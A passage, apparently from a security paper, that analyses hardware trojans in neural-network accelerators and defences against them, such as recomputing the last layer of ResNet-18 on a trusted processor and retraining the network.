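Internal monitoring may be possible with less computation because both trojans act at the end of the network, where one changes a logit and the other replaces weights in the last layer. The owner could recalculate the last layer on a trusted processor, using the activations that enter it. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this takes 512,000 multiplications, roughly 0.03% of the about 1.8 billion needed for the whole network. Neither trojan would change the processor's answer, so a disagreement with the chip would reveal the attack. The accelerator has to return these activations,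 which some dedicated designs don't do.

An attacker who knew of this check would move the payload to an earlier layer. There, the owner's training choices, such as using tanh instead of ReLU, could force the trojan to change many more neurons, although the check provides most of the protection.

The best argument for retraining alongside hardware checks is that it may force the attacker to use a larger circuit, which is easier to find, or to get repeated access to devices in use. A customer who can't inspect a chip can still retrain the network, and removing tuned neurons takes away one of the smallest known trojans. But an attacker who only wants the device to fail at some point can use a counter as the trigger, and retraining doesn't make that trigger any harder to build.
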